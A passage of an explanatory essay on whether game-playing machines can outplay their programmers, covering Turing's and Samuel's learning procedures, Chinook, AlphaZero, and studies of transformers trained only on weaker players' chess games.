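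But Bigelow's reply leaves out what the machine learns from the games. Whether a change leads to more wins depends on chess, and the designer may have no idea beforehand. A game can end in three ways, so its result gives at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. Picking the best of 1,000 sets of criteria takes about 10 bits, which means at least seven games, and in practice far more because the better player doesn't always win. Learning this way is slow, but the machine gains information that its designer never had.

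Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that analysis and strategy cannot be separated. This is a better objection, because judging a position means estimating what further analysis would show. For example, Turing's program avoids the fork in the 2012 game by searching five plies, but a two-ply program could also avoid it with an evaluation that gives a lower score to any position where a pawn is about to attack two pieces. Ashby's method of selection blurs the distinction further, because the machine plays its test games to the end and keeps what it learns as new criteria. In a sense, it does some of its analysis before the real game starts.

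Wiesner's objection makes it hard to say how much of a particular win came from judgement, but Ashby's test can still be useful. If two programs search to the same depth and one keeps winning, it has the better evaluation for that depth. Comparing a program with its designer is harder because people don't search to a fixed depth and can't easily avoid seeing further along some lines than others. The simplest solution is to limit only the machine. If it looks three moves ahead and still beats a designer who may look as far as he likes, its wins can't come from deeper search. Programs that learn their own evaluation, such as AlphaZero, are the most likely to pass such a test.

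## Playing better than the programmer by learning

After his argument from speed, Turing went back to question (iv), whether a chess machine could profit from experience. He thought it quite possible to program a machine to try out variations in its method of play, such as different piece values, and adopt whichever gave the most satisfactory results. He did not say how to judge the results, but the obvious way is to play games, as in Ashby's scheme:

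1. Change one number in the rules. For example, lower the value of a queen from 10 to 9.
2. Play a match between the old rules and the new ones, with each taking White in half the games.
3. Keep the change if the new rules score more than half the points. Otherwise restore the old value.
4. Change another number and repeat.

Suppose each side has a queen, two rooks and 10 points of other material, and White can exchange its queen for both of Black's rooks. If the queen is worth 10 points, both sides end up with 20 points and W/B stays at 1. If it is worth 9, White has 20 points to Black's 19, W/B rises to 1.05, and the machine makes the exchange. The programmer does not need to know whether the exchange is wise, because the match will give some evidence.

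It may take a long match to show that new rules are better than the old ones. If the new rules win 40 games out of 100, draw 30 and lose 30, they score 55 points and the machine keeps the change. But if the two sets of rules were equally good and drew as often, one would still score at least that high against the other about one time in eight. Over 400 games, an equally good set would do as well less than one time in a hundred. The games would also have to start from different positions, because Turing's rules leave almost nothing to chance and two copies would otherwise keep repeating the same game. Turing could not have tried this by hand, since at fifteen minutes a move, a hundred games as long as the recorded one would take more than 1,400 hours.

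Turing said one could certainly call this learning, though it was "not quite representative of learning as we know it". He didn't explain why, but one limitation is that the procedure only adjusts numbers already in the rules. No choice of piece values will enable the paper machine to detect a fork, whereas a beginner who has lost a few pieces to forks starts looking out for them. His next suggestion, a search for new types of combination (forcing sequences of moves, often with a sacrifice), would go beyond adjusting numbers, but he gave no method for it.

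Copeland calls the first procedure an early example of a genetic algorithm, a method that improves programs by a process like natural evolution. The procedure has variation and selection, but it lacks the population of competitors and the mixing of two parents' features that are typical of genetic algorithms today, so "trial and error" describes it just as well.

Turing had already called for "a machine that can learn from experience" in his 1947 lecture. He hoped that a memory of a few million binary digits would allow real progress, especially in a limited field such as chess. He thought a learning machine needed contact with human beings to adapt to their standards, and that chess was suitable because the opponent's moves would provide this contact. The first well-known learning program, however, got much of its practice without a human opponent.

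### Samuel's draughts program

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described two ways for a draughts program to learn. The program ran on an IBM 704 computer and took about 30 seconds a move. It normally searched at least three plies ahead, and further when captures were possible.

The first method was rote learning, in which the program stored positions with the scores that its look-ahead search had given them. If a three-ply search ends at a stored position whose score came from another three-ply search, the result is as good as a six-ply search. The program can store that result too and build on it later, so it calculates further by reusing work from earlier games. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had not improved much.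 Samuel rated it a "rather better-than-average novice".

The second method changed how the program evaluated positions. The program scored a position by adding up 16 terms, such as mobility, each multiplied by a weight. It chose these terms from 38 that Samuel had supplied. He added a separate term for the number of pieces that the program could not change, because if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would only get better at losing its pieces.

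The program learned partly by playing against a copy of itself. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights during the game, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. At each turn, Alpha compared the score it had given the position a move earlier with the score its look-ahead search now produced. If the new score was higher, the terms that had counted in Alpha's favour had probably been given too little weight, so Alpha tended to increase their weights. It also replaced terms that seemed useless. When Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. After Alpha had lost about three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case it was stuck with a bad combination of weights.

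Copeland presents this as one of the first genetic algorithms, in which the computer made small changes to Alpha and kept them if Alpha then did better. But in Samuel's account, the look-ahead search showed which way to move the weights, so the changes were not blind trials. Alpha therefore learned much faster than a machine using Turing's procedure would, because it got about 20 corrections per game instead of a single result.

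In the first test, Alpha began with 16 arbitrarily chosen, equally weighted terms and played 28 games against Beta. Its play was extremely poor in the first seven games. By the third group of seven, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end Samuel thought it was close to a better-than-average player. But the learning was erratic, and Alpha lost five of the last seven games. After Samuel made the program more stable, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6 of the first 28 games in a new series, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses in the first test. He warned that the two results were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had sometimes stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights.

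Samuel concluded that a computer could learn to play better draughts than the person who wrote its program, and that 8 or 10 hours of playing time was enough. This is almost the exact opposite of the saying that a machine cannot play chess better than its programmer. His evidence came from self-play, games from books and other people's experience of the program, and he reported no match between himself and the program. The claim is still easy to believe, because in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) Samuel described the programmer as "not a very good checker player". Outplaying a weak programmer is less impressive, but it is enough to refute a saying about all programmers.

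The program later gained an undeserved reputation. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM's *Research News* called one of the nation's foremost players. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, point out that Nealey never reached master level. In an analysis reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Schaeffer found that Nealey gave up a draw by moving the last piece guarding his back row. The program then blundered, giving him another chance to draw, but he missed it. In a six-game rematch by post, Nealey won one game and drew the other five.

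The program did worse against the best players. Schaeffer and Lake report that in 1965 it lost all eight of its games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were then playing for the world championship. Samuel mentions only Hellman, who won four games by post but drew a hurried one over the board. Samuel admitted in an unfinished epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. III* (1980), that even players below master level had found ways to lead a later version into positions it played very badly. He called its improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that his learning method had much merit, but none of this shows that he could have beaten the program.

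Chinook, the program that eventually overtook the best human players, relied much less on learning. Schaeffer and his colleagues began it in 1989 and worked out its evaluation in long discussions with a draughts expert. It searched at least 19 plies deep on average in tournament games and had perfect information on every position with eight pieces or fewer. It became world champion in 1994, when Marion Tinsley withdrew because of ill health after six draws. Schaeffer and Lake report that it lost only one of its last 242 games against the world's strongest players. Until the 1990s, then, the history of draughts supported Turing's argument from speed better than it supported his hopes for learning.

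### AlphaZero

In March 2016, the company DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, 4–1. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that experts had expected even grandmaster-level Go programs to be at least ten years away. AlphaGo was first trained on human games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, learned chess by self-play from the rules alone. Its programmers gave it no human games, piece values or list of evaluation terms.

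AlphaZero's evaluation is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns a position into a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. These numbers start out random, so it plays badly at first. Before each move, AlphaZero looks ahead mainly along moves to which the network gives high probabilities, averages the estimates it finds, and tends to play the moves it has explored most. After the game, training adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides a better search. Samuel's program also used look-ahead to correct its evaluation, but it could only choose and combine features from his list.

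David Silver and colleagues described AlphaZero's results in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go Through Self-Play* (2018). AlphaZero trained for nine hours, about as long as Samuel's program, but on thousands of specialised chips that let it play 44 million games. It overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training.

In the first match, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. Critics objected to the conditions, including a fixed minute for each move, which prevented Stockfish from saving time for difficult positions. In the match reported in 2018, each side had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaZero as "far surpassing" Stockfish. That somewhat overstates the difference,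 since AlphaZero's score of 57% corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points, although 155 wins to 6 is much too one-sided to be luck.

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. With the best possible pruning and thirty moves in each position, a program that is a thousand times faster can search about four plies deeper. AlphaZero must have made up for this by being much better at choosing which positions to examine or at judging them. However, it did far more arithmetic on each position, using specialised chips that Stockfish did not have. The match therefore shows that AlphaZero needed to examine fewer positions, but not that it needed less computing.

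By Ashby's standard, AlphaZero outplayed Stockfish, but it still examined many more positions than its designers could. A fairer comparison with people would remove the machine's search. Ruoss and colleagues came close to this in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). Their network scores each legal move without searching through replies, and it reached a rating of 2895 against human players in fast games on Lichess. Its judgment is very good, but it learned from millions of positions that Stockfish had evaluated by searching, so it relied on calculation done earlier, much as Samuel's rote learning did.

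### Learning only from weaker players

AlphaZero learned without human games. It is harder to see how a program that only learns to predict people's moves could play better than they do. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this is possible with transformers, the type of neural network used in language models. They took games played on Lichess between January and October 2023 and trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained only the text of the games, without board positions, the rules or the players' ratings.

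Each model played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. It lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers calculated its rating with Glicko-2, a system similar to Elo. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached roughly 1500, well above anyone whose games they had learned from. The third model did not get past 1500.

The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses from its predictions. At temperature 1, the model plays a move 30% of the time if its predicted probability is 30%. At a temperature close to 0, the model almost always plays the move with the highest predicted probability.

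Suppose three players each understand a different third of all positions. They always find the best move in the positions they understand and pick at random from thirty legal moves in the rest. In any position, one player knows the best move and two are guessing. A model that perfectly predicts how often they play each move will give the best move a probability of 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/30), or about 36%, and each of the other moves about 2%. At temperature 1, the model plays the best move 36% of the time, as often as each player does. The usual formula for a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 0.5, the best move's probability rises to 90%, and near 0 it is practically 100%. At these lower temperatures the model plays better than all three players, even though two of them are guessing in every position.

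This works because the guesses are spread over many moves. If the two weaker players fell for the same trap, the model would give the losing move a probability of about two thirds, and at a low temperature it would play that move every time. Zhang and colleagues think that a lack of variety also explains the failure of the third model. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes more random mistakes, but random mistakes alone don't account for the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. Moves in the games of players rated up to 1500 were indeed less varied, but the researchers could measure this only in positions that occurred often, which excludes most of the middle game.

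Most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding occasional blunders. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, a temperature of 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 in some positions. Its moves matched Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time, up from 23%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can beat even a single teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random. Turing's paper machine did not benefit in this way because it shared his habitual oversights, and averaging does not remove a mistake that a player makes consistently.

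The researchers caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu and colleagues distinguish removing errors from two other ways a model can surpass its sources. It can learn which expert to follow in each situation, or it can combine knowledge from different experts. They studied all three with simulated experts who each knew part of an artificial collection of facts, so their results provide little direct evidence about chess.

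### New ideas for grandmasters

Turing imagined a machine that finds new types of combination. It would have to do more than play well, because he wanted the results to be "quite new, and also interesting to the programmer". Plaat reports that Go players study AlphaGo's unusual moves and try to learn from them. This shows that they find the moves interesting, but a surprising move may not contain a reusable idea.

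Schut and colleagues tested this more directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that might correspond to chess concepts. They kept a concept only if it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions and was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts and studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. All four did better on a second set of puzzles than they had on the first.

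The sample of four grandmasters was small, and practice with this sort of puzzle may account for some of the improvement. The correct answers were AlphaZero's own choices, so the grandmasters were learning to agree with AlphaZero, which is not quite the same as learning to win more games. Even so, the result would be hard to explain if AlphaZero played well only by calculating further, because the grandmasters could not copy its speed. The concepts were often long-term plans rather than combinations in the usual sense. They are still the closest thing so far to what Turing had in mind, although people had to search the network to find them.

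### Chess programs and language models in 2026

Today's strongest chess programs use both of Turing's routes. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network, as Zhang and colleagues describe, but still relies on a fast search with alpha-beta pruning. No human player can compete with such programs, not even the people who write them.

The playing strength of general language models is harder to judge. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for such models on the website Kaggle, beating xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final. This result only compares the models with each other, and it is too old to show what the models of late 2026 can do. A model that can run other software could also use Stockfish to choose its moves, and it would then play better than any of its programmers because of Stockfish's skill rather than its own.
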